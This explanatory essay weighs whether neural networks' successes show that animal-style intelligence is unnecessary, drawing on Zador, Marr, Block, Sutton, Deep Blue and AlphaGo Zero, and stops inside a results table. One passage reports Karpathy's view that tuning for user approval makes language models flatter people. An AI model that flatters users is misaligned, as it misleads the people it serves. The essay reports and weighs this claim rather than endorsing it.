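# Does the success of neural networks show that animal-style intelligence is not needed for capable systems?

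## Neural networks, symbolic AI and animal intelligence

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, with connection strengths learned from data rather than set by a programmer. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. For decades the main alternative was the symbolic system, in which people wrote down facts and rules and the computer reasoned over them. Neural networks have since overtaken symbolic systems in most of the fields where the two competed, without anything much like an animal's upbringing.

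The success of neural networks has revived an old question about what intelligence requires. Some people conclude that a capable system needs neither the equipment of an animal mind nor explicit symbols. Some critics reply that the networks depend on intelligence that humans had already put into words. Others reply that animals still do things no machine can, or that symbols have returned, either inside the networks or in the tools they use. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) took one of the strongest positions on the animal side, arguing that a machine that can do what people do will have to follow the brain's design principles.

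### How a neural network learns

Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after squeezing it into a fixed range. Training means finding good weights.

Take a single unit, leave out the squeezing, and give it the inputs 1 and 0.5 and the weights 0.4 and −0.2. Its output is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose the right answer is 1. The error, measured as the squared difference, is 0.7² = 0.49. Calculus gives the slope of that error for each weight, meaning how fast the error would change if the weight went up a little. The method called gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill:

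new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slopes here are −1.4 and −0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.54 and −0.13, the output rises to 0.475 and the error drops to about 0.28. A large network does the same for billions of weights at once, over a huge number of examples. Backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the error at the output to get the slope for every weight in the earlier layers.

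The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network trained to sort photographs of faces into male and female without being told what to look for. The network starts with random weights and takes the brightness of each pixel as input. After many rounds of small corrections to the weights, it may do a good job on faces outside the training set.

Training examples alone don't determine how a learner will treat new faces, because any finite set of examples fits many different rules. The learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favour one of those rules over the others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up notation in which "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string. A learner that relies on the number line might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, while one that favours strings sharing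 characters with the example might guess "3,4 -> 3". Both guesses fit the example.

A language model learns in the same way from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Gradient descent then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the text already contains the correct answer, nobody has to label the data, and the training set can contain trillions of tokens.

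Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. The network acts, for instance by writing a whole answer, and receives a reward, a number that rates how well it did. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. When a task has many steps, the aim is to maximize the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a solution passes a test. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that are not in the data. But it is slow, because a reward may arrive only once, at the end of a long piece of work, whereas pretraining corrects the network at every token.

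### How a symbolic program works

A symbolic system represents things by discrete symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. Here is about the smallest useful one. It holds two facts, "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Bob is a parent of Carol", and one rule:

If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

The program looks for facts that match the "if" part. They match when X is Ann, Y is Bob and Z is Carol, so the program adds the fact that Ann is a grandparent of Carol. The rule works for any three names, including names the programmer never thought of. The conclusion also depends on how the symbols are arranged. If the first fact were reversed, so that Bob is a parent of Ann, the conclusion would no longer follow.

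A small symbolic program that can represent "Ann is a parent of Bob" can also represent "Bob is a parent of Ann". When a mind has this property, philosophers call it systematicity, meaning that whoever can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts learned separately. The program has both properties automatically, but researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether trained networks have them at all.

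The drawback is that people have to supply everything. If the family includes a stepfather, somebody must decide how the program should treat him and write another rule. Facts, rules and features written in this way are called hand-built knowledge, and ordinary life turned out to require an enormous amount of it. Asim Munawar of IBM said that writing down all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed" (*Neurosymbolic AI*, Communications of the ACM, about 2022).

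### The parts of animal-style intelligence

"Animal-style" is a looser term than "neural network" or "symbolic AI", and is easiest to explain with an example. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) set up artificial branches for free-ranging fox squirrels. In one experiment, five squirrels had to jump a longer gap than in the previous experiment, from a thin steel beam that bent almost three times as much as any launching point used there. At first they missed the ideal landing by up to half a body length. They improved over five tries, mainly by changing their take-off speed. None fell, because squirrels that came in too low or too high swung under or over the perch and hung on.

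Five tries is very few, but these squirrels had presumably been jumping about in trees for most of their lives, and Hunt and colleagues describe what they learned as the recalibration of a skill they already had. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of their fast learning came from a squirrel's build, from instinct or from earlier practice. Asking whether a machine needs "animal-style intelligence" combines all of these, so it helps to divide that intelligence into six things, any of which a system could have or lack.

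The most obvious feature of animal intelligence is a body, with sensors and limbs, in a physical world that resists its actions. Researchers can test what a body contributes by comparing systems with and without one on the same problem. Having a body doesn't guarantee the other features of animal intelligence, since a factory arm that repeats a fixed movement has a body but learns nothing.

Inborn structure is whatever structure a nervous system has before its first experience. Biologists can isolate it by having foster parents of another species raise the young. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador cites experiments in which pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dug like their biological parents. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Understanding the animal brain could help robots wash your dishes*, he makes the same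 point with squirrels, which learn to jump from tree to tree while mice don't. The genome can't hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain, at least in mammals. Zador estimates that listing the roughly 10¹⁴ connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of thousands of times what the human genome could store, so animals must inherit mostly rules for growing a brain.

Evolved drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity determine what goals an animal's learning serves. They differ from an engineer's reward signal in their origin and in how closely they are tied to the body. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) list energy levels, pain and arousal among the internal signals that steer what an animal attends to and when it learns, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*.

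Learning from one's own actions is another separate ability, which Dupoux and colleagues contrast with learning by observation. Human infants do both. Between six and nine months, babies specialize in human faces and lose the ability to tell monkey faces apart, simply through what they see. But they learn to walk by trial and error. They roll, crawl and wobble first, rather than starting by imitating adults. Pretraining on text is a form of learning by observation, and reinforcement learning is a form of learning by action. Dupoux and colleagues point out that children switch between the two all day, whereas engineers train a model in separate phases, in an order they fixed beforehand.

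Continual learning means permanently changing what one knows while working, without a separate training stage and without losing earlier skills. Developers ordinarily train an AI model, freeze its weights and only then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Users may think a chatbot keeps learning because it can bring up things they told it last month, but according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the software looks these up in a separate store of notes and the weights stay the same. A model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, again without changing its weights. Notes and examples are different mechanisms from continual learning, though whether they could fully replace it is an open question.

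The last feature of animal-style intelligence is learning from little data. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn their language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model uses trillions. They attribute the gap to inductive bias. A learner that already leans towards the right sort of answer needs fewer examples to find it. An animal could get that bias from its genes and a network could get it from earlier training, so learning from little data is related to having inborn structure but doesn't require it.

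### Different pressures, different minds

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed an explanation, in *The space of minds*, for why animals and language models differ on so many of these points. On his account, animal minds occupy one small region in a large space of possible minds because natural selection is a particular kind of optimization. It favoured a body that keeps itself alive in a dangerous world, along with drives for status and reproduction. In social animals it also favoured a great deal of thinking about other animals. It tuned the balance between exploring and exploiting too, which is how he accounts for play and curiosity.

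Language models developed under different pressures from animals. Most of their training signal came from imitating human text, which produces a mimic of anything in that text. Reinforcement learning on sets of tasks then favours models that guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a product on their users and keep the ones that bring people back, which Karpathy blames for the models' tendency to flatter. The hardware and the learning algorithm differ from an animal's as well, but Karpathy gives most weight to the objective because, in the long run, it determines where the optimization ends up.

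Karpathy's account is very useful for organizing the differences, but it is weaker as evidence because he measured nothing, and each step from a pressure to a trait is a hypothesis. The one about flattery would be easy enough to check by comparing models before and after tuning for users' approval. The claim about generality looks shakier. Karpathy expects animals to be good all-rounders because an animal that fails at any one task may die, while a model can excel at one task and fail badly at a similar one without any such penalty. But Zador argues that selection pushes animals to restrict their learning to what their own survival requires, which would explain why a mouse never takes to living in trees. Animals therefore also have gaps in their abilities, though these seldom matter where the animal lives.

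Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but he writes that they are still rooted in animal intelligence because they are trained on what humans have made. Text written by a frightened or ambitious person carries traces of that fear or ambition, and a good enough predictor of text has to pick them up. This weakens any simple contrast between the two kinds of intelligence.

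### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

Arguments about neural networks tend to run three oppositions together: learned against hand-built, animal-like against not, and symbolic against not. History explains why. The symbolic programs of the 1960s to 1980s were mostly hand-built and took their cues from human reasoning, while neural networks learned from data and took theirs from neurons. (So the side that won had borrowed from animals in the first place, which ought to make anyone careful about what its victory proves.)

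Four examples are enough to distinguish the oppositions. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Two decades later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

| System | Source of its skill | Marks of animal intelligence | Explicit symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Mostly hand-built | None | Yes: positions, rules of play, search |
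| AlphaZero | Games against itself; people supplied the rules of play | Learning from its own actions | Yes in the search, none written into the network |
| Language model | Mostly human text | Some learning from its own actions, during training | In its data and often its tools; researchers disagree about the inside |
| Squirrel | Evolution and its own experience | All six | Researchers disagree |

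AlphaZero learns to play chess, while Deep Blue relies on hand-built chess knowledge, but both search through explicit moves and positions. AlphaZero's success is therefore evidence against hand-built chess knowledge, but not for or against symbols. Some systems combine these traits in ways the table doesn't show. An engineer can work out equations that keep a robot upright, and the resulting system is hand-built and has a body but contains no symbolic rules. Munawar's group at IBM works on what it calls logical neural networks, which are symbolic by design and can learn new rules from data.

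The squirrel doesn't fit well into the contrast between hand-built and learned systems, because nobody built it and it didn't learn its instincts. Zador accounts for this with two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, works over generations and sets up the brain, while the inner loop, learning, works within a single life. A network's training has to do what both loops do for an animal, and he suggests, half-seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as supervised learning. Comparing the amount of data a network needs with the amount a child needs therefore leaves out what evolution contributed to the child.

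Philosophers and scientists have never agreed on whether brains use symbols. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Communications of the ACM that people have no discrete symbols, only patterns of activity in neurons. Those patterns could still amount to symbols at a higher level of description, much as the voltages in a computer chip do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who hold this view implementational connectionists. They think the brain is both a neural network and a symbolic processor. If they are right, animal intelligence is itself symbolic, and a network that became more like a brain would also become more symbolic.

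### Four places where symbols can be

The claim that symbolic structure is necessary has a similar problem, because it leaves open where the structure has to be. Suppose a computer system correctly multiplies 347 by 29. A programmer may have written the multiplication procedure into it, training may have produced a mechanism inside a network that carries digits from column to column, or a network may have passed the problem to a calculator. A network's training text also certainly contained numerals and worked sums, which are symbols that people had already arranged. The claim that the system needed symbols means something different in each case, even though the answer is the same.

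In one version of the symbolic view, engineers must build symbols into a system's design. A capable network without built-in symbols would refute this. When LeCun was asked whether networks need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols, he answered "Absolutely not!" But it is not always clear whether a network has such a mechanism. The designers of the transformer, which underlies most language models, did not write grammar into it, but they did build in a way for information at one position in a text to direct attention to another position. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to the way a symbolic program looks things up in memory.

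A different claim is that symbols form inside the network during training. Its defenders predict that any network good enough at reasoning will have built symbolic machinery, so good performance can't refute the claim. Researchers can only check it by looking inside the network, and they need a standard for what would count as symbolic machinery. In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an influential standard, under which a representation is sentence-like if having it requires having its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John". A network could fail that standard and still handle the sentence correctly, because the information about John may be recoverable from a pattern of activity in which no separate piece stands for him.

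Another claim is that networks become good at symbolic tasks only because people train them on the output of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues think this data matters a great deal. The natural test is to take it away, and they report that networks trained on child-sized amounts of language, or on first-person video, don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. This result isn't decisive, because those networks had far less data of any kind, and that alone could explain their weaker abilities.

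Finally, the symbols can sit outside the network, in a program interpreter, a planner or a proof checker. A system that joins a network to such explicit machinery is neurosymbolic, and the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory is often called a harness. People who argue for outside symbols usually want guarantees. Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank transfer, where money that leaves one account must always arrive in another, whatever neural networks the bank's software may contain. A network that gets this right almost every time is not good enough for a bank. Someone who insists on symbols for that reason may have no view about how a mind works, and can agree with LeCun about what belongs inside the network.

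## The argument from success and what "needed" means

In the Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models already have general intelligence. The four researchers, who come from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, cite gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have because of how they evolved. They put the body in the second group. In an extract in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

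Their reasoning is one case of a more general argument:

1. Neural networks perform demanding tasks well.
2. They do so without the mechanisms of animal cognition.
3. If a system succeeds at a task without some mechanism, then that mechanism is not necessary for success at that task.

Conclusion: capable systems do not need animal cognition.

The third premise follows from what "necessary" means. A mechanism is necessary for a task if every possible system that does the task has that mechanism, so a single system that does the task without it is a counterexample. For example, a chess program without a body shows that playing chess does not require a body.

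But it shows nothing about climbing trees. The conclusion is about "capable systems" in general, so it also covers tasks that no network has yet done. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, for example that the remaining tasks are similar enough to those already done, and most of the disagreement is about this premise. Defining "capable" as "able to do what networks now do" would make the conclusion follow, but the conclusion would then only summarize results so far.

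Commenters at Daily Nous found a similar problem in the Nature essay. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then set motor control aside when they discuss the objection about bodies. Will Conner added that Hawking had a body and lived in a physical environment all his life, which makes him a poor example of a mind without a body.

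The argument also has a gap in the other direction, because "animal cognition" covers several features. Suppose a system can learn what happens to a cup pushed off a table only if it has either a body to push with or a library written by people who had bodies. Neither would be strictly necessary, since each could substitute for the other, but a system with neither could not learn what happens to the cup. A language model's success without a body is compatible with this.

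### Running, producing and saving energy

The claim that capable systems don't need animal intelligence may be true of running a system but false of producing one. A finished language model can answer questions with no human involved, but its developers couldn't have trained it without human text. Similarly, a finished stone arch stands without the timber frame its builders needed to hold it up during construction. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes nature as the only system known to have created human-like intelligence. If Chen and colleagues are right, there is now a second such system, but it started from text that humans had written.

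"Needed" can also mean "needed for a capable system to be efficient". Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, compare the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, an early large language model. At 20 watts, a brain would take about 5,700 years to use that much energy. The comparison isn't quite fair, since developers train a model once for many users, and the brain's figure leaves out the energy used over the course of evolution. Still, brains use very little energy, and Zador and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely neurons fire, in much of the cortex perhaps less than once a second. *Biological Engineering* (2025) reports that copying more features of real nerve cells into artificial networks reduces the computation needed to solve a problem.

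All of this is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't show that a capable system must work like one. Chen and colleagues make the same point about slow learning. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

### Marr's three levels

Even for a single task, people can disagree about whether two systems work "the same way" because they describe the systems at different levels. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The middle level covers the representation (how the device encodes its information) and the algorithm (the step-by-step procedure). The bottom level is the physical machinery.

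To add 37 and 25 in ordinary digits, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, and then add 3, 2 and 1 to get 6. The answer is 62.

In Roman numerals the problem is XXXVII + XXV. You combine all the letters, which gives you five Xs, two Vs and two Is. Then you trade the two Vs for another X, and five of the six Xs for an L. That leaves LXII, which is 62 again. (You have to write out numerals like IV as IIII first.) This procedure doesn't use columns or require you to know that 7 and 5 make 12.

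| Level | Digits in columns | Roman numerals in a heap |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum | The sum |
| Representation and algorithm | Digits; add from the right and carry | Letters; pool them and trade up |
| Physical machinery | A child with a pencil, or a till's transistors | Pen and paper, or marked pebbles |

Columns and transistors are therefore unnecessary for totalling a bill. Marr argues that addition is necessary, because it is defined by the conditions that any fair bill has to meet: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Any device that does the job therefore has to add.

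A network that does the same task as an animal matches the animal by definition at the top level, the computation, just as both ways of finding 62 are addition. The network's success can therefore show that the animal's algorithm or tissue is unnecessary, but not that the computation is. Griffiths and colleagues apply this to symbols. They think logic and grammar describe the problems that people and language models both have to solve, while networks better describe how they solve them. On their view, symbols belong in any good description of the task, whether or not anything inside the system looks like a symbol.

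Nobody has a list of conditions for intelligence like the one for a fair bill. Even "seeing" is too vague for such a list, because what it requires depends on what it is for. Marr describes how a housefly's vision gives it a few triggers, such as a signal to land when a surface looms up fast enough, and probably no picture of the world around it. People who say that machines and animals must share something at an abstract level therefore still have to specify what it is.

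Researchers can tell algorithms apart from the outside by looking at their mistakes. If the correct sum is 62, somebody who forgets to carry gets 52, while somebody adding Roman numerals who loses a V gets 57. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of experiments on human perception, but they kept their account of what the brain was computing. Equal test scores are thus weak evidence that two systems work alike, and if their patterns of error differ, that is fairly good evidence that they don't.

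### Aeroplanes and birds

People often say that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, notes that they offer this as a reason for AI researchers to ignore biology. The comparison works well for one sense of "needed". In steady flight,

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

where the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The same formula applies to a gliding gull and an airliner, and it has no term for feathers or flapping. Marr used birds to make this point about brains: studying feathers alone won't explain flight, but once you understand aerodynamics, the feathers make sense. Flapping is a dispensable mechanism, while any winged craft in level flight has to produce enough lift to hold up its weight.

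Zador and colleagues think the analogy fails, because aircraft designers were never aiming at "bird-level" flight. Aeroplanes beat birds on speed, range and cargo, but an engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would benefit from studying birds closely. *Biological Engineering* partly supports them. Fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre less well than animals, and small machines with flapping wings now do better on precision and energy use. But this is evidence about which design works best, and even hovering doesn't strictly require a bird's method, since helicopters hover without flapping wings.

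Zador and colleagues also point out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Otto Lilienthal wrote a book about them. This is a claim about how people produced aeroplanes, and it shows that studying birds helped, but not that it was necessary.

George has a different worry. He writes that a flight researcher who ignores birds will define a score for flight and end up building a catapult. If the score is distance travelled through the air, a catapult may do very well. The problem could therefore be in the first premise, because a high score may not measure the ability people had in mind. Anyone can see the difference between a stone and a swallow in the air, but two identical exam results don't show what produced them.

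### Block's table machine

The philosopher Ned Block gives an extreme case of this worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, a team writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible, and a machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C. The machine would pass any hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list thought of every clever reply. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

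The table machine doesn't affect the argument from success if "capable" means "performs the task". The machine converses without thinking, so thinking isn't necessary for conversing. If "capable" means "intelligent", the argument fails, because performance no longer guarantees intelligence. The machine also shows that a system can need no intelligence to run but an enormous amount to build.

Block's lookup table could never exist in practice. He considers the objection that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ sensible ones, would require (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the table only has to be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence. That seems right for definitions, but what real systems need also depends on physics. A network with a trillion weights can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰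 conversations, so it must be using something far more compact than a table, and this might or might not resemble what animals use.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table as an objection to Chen and colleagues in the Daily Nous comments. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the table machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, and that its inner workings are irrelevant.

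Block's view is that some ways of producing good behaviour don't count as intelligence but many others do, so his argument doesn't support the claim that machines must be built like animals. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to run on quite different engineering principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

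### One function in many materials

The Martians illustrate what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that different kinds of physical thing can have the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 with the example of pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ a great deal, and a robot might feel it too. If so, pain can't be identical to any one kind of brain state. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that humans have memories because of the hippocampus and bees because of structures called mushroom bodies.

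If Putnam was right, the success of silicon networks is unsurprising. But different materials can run the same algorithm, as the child and the till do, so his original argument leaves open whether a thinking machine could also use a different algorithm. Putnam later argued that it could, and that systems in different computational states can share a mental state.

David Lewis answered that pain might be one kind of brain state in humans and another in molluscs, much as the winning lottery number differs from week to week. It helps to qualify "needed" in the same way, by specifying what kind of system has the need. A human with a badly damaged hippocampus may be unable to form new memories of events, so humans need a hippocampus, but it doesn't follow that bees or computers do.

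Some researchers now doubt that nature offers many clear examples of different structures doing the same job. In one experiment, surgeons redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. Sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The case might therefore show that different tissue can develop towards the same structure when it has the same task. If that happens in networks too, a system could start out quite unlike an animal and end up with some of the same mechanisms.

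### The reverse mistake

Animals show that their kind of intelligence is sufficient, but no number of them can show that it is the only kind that works. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all four groups flew by flapping. Propeller aircraft later showed that flapping isn't required, but a careful observer in 1850, with four independent cases and no counterexamples, might have concluded that it was. Evolution had to build wings out of living tissue, and propellers never arose.

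Zador and colleagues come close to this mistake when they quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that abstract thought works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. They infer that most of the work in building general AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, and that human-level intelligence is a comparatively small step from there. Evolution may have followed that order, but the olympiad results that Chen and colleagues cite came from models without bodies. A defender of Moravec can answer that those models learned from people who have bodies.

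### What would refute each premise

The first premise, that networks do demanding tasks well, would fail if their success depended on having seen the answers. Testers can check this by giving the networks new problems of the same kind and difficulty, written after training ended. A steep drop in scores would mean that the networks had been doing a different, easier task.

To refute the claim that networks work without animal mechanisms, researchers would have to find such a mechanism inside a successful network and show that disabling it ruins the network's performance. Karpathy's point that animals and language models formed under different pressures doesn't rule out such a mechanism, since different pressures can lead to the same solution. One neuroscientist in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) thinks modern AI is more like the brain than people suppose,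 at least for some tasks.

No experiment could refute the third premise, because it only states what "necessary" means. But an experiment can show that someone has misapplied it, because the system had the supposedly missing ingredient all along, borrowed from an outside source. Block's chess player seems to need no skill at chess until you put the grandmasters in separate rooms and make him choose his own moves. The equivalent test for a network is to take away the human text, the tools or the human helper and see whether it still succeeds.

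A single task that provably requires some part of animal cognition, in the way that Marr's conditions require addition, would refute the wider conclusion that capable systems in general don't need animal-style intelligence. A long record of failure at one task would be weaker evidence, because the next design might succeed. Zador and colleagues propose candidates for such a task, such as having an artificial beaver build a dam. If a machine built the dam without any animal-like mechanism, that task would be ruled out.

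## Learned systems against hand-built knowledge

Much of the evidence that neural networks do demanding tasks well comes from contests with programs built on human knowledge. In the two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from such contests that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject "by a large margin".

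Sutton's reason is that computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, while researchers tend to work as if the computer they have now is the one they will always have. On a fixed computer, adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But a few years later everyone has a much faster machine, and a program that can use the extra computation outperforms one that relies on expert knowledge. Sutton names search, which means trying out possible sequences of actions, and learning as two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

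In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton grants that hand-built knowledge "always helps in the short term". He argues that its benefits later level off and that it even hinders progress, because it complicates programs and researchers become attached to it. His argument also covers search, which doesn't require a neural network, so he isn't claiming that neural networks in particular always win. Nor does he object to copying animals, since the approach he says fails is "building in how we think we think", and borrowing a learning method from rats wouldn't do that.

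The physicist Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately", Sutton's word for when general methods win, could mean five years or a hundred. That makes the claim hard to refute, because wherever a hand-built program is still ahead, a defender can say that computers aren't fast enough yet. The main evidence is therefore the past contests, all of which took place before 2025. They show which methods beat which, but they aren't a guide to what AI can do today.

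### Chess before neural networks

A traditional chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score its opponent can't prevent. The computation needed grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with 10 possible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million.

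Deep Blue won its May 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. It had 480 special chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). Sutton counts this as a victory for massive search over efforts to make programs understand chess the way people do.

But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its chips recognized about 8,000 features of a position, and the team created and tuned the large majority of them by hand. One feature concerned a rook stuck behind its own pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Campbell and colleagues write that this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

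Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Over the next 15 months, the team more than doubled the number of chips and expanded the scoring from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring. Because both changed, the two matches are at best a poor experiment, and nobody can tell which change led to Deep Blue's win in the rematch. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which seems right. He also guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

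The match is no evidence for neural networks, because Deep Blue didn't contain one. Sutton himself says that learning didn't play a big role in it. Learning did play a small role when the team tried an automatic tool on the weights for pawns sheltering the king and found that their hand-set values were systematically too low.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Deep Blue's style of search didn't work for Go. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions were also hard to score, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

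Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. DeepMind trained its networks first on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself (Silver et al., 2016). AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program called AlphaGo Zero that learned as follows:

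1. A network with random weights takes in a board position. It gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. The network judges that position, and the program averages the judgement into the record of every move that led there.
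3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often. It plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the results of the search, and its estimate of the winner gets closer to what happened.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which produces better training data.

At every turn within a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

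Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average evaluation so far of the positions that followed the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the network gave the move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

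Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 13 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 4 / 4 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The program tries B next, even though A has the better average and the network gives A a higher probability. Suppose this simulation ends in a position that the network rates at 0.45. B's average rises to (3 × 0.05 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.15, so the program tries B again. If B keeps doing that well, then after 100 simulations the visits will be roughly 14 for A, 85 for B and 1 for C. Training then moves the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% towards 14%, 85% and 1%.

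This is how the program can improve without a teacher. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes, so the network has something to learn from at every move instead of only at the end of the game. The search also matters during play. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network playing alone, without any search, scored 3,055. (Some researchers therefore call such programs hybrids of a network and a symbolic method.)

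AlphaGo Zero's designers still supplied the exact rules of Go, which its search needs to compute the position after each move. They also supplied a scoring rule, a network shaped to fit the 19 × 19 grid, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

### The match results

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It played chess against Stockfish and shogi against Elmo, both hand-built programs that had won computer championships. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

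| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
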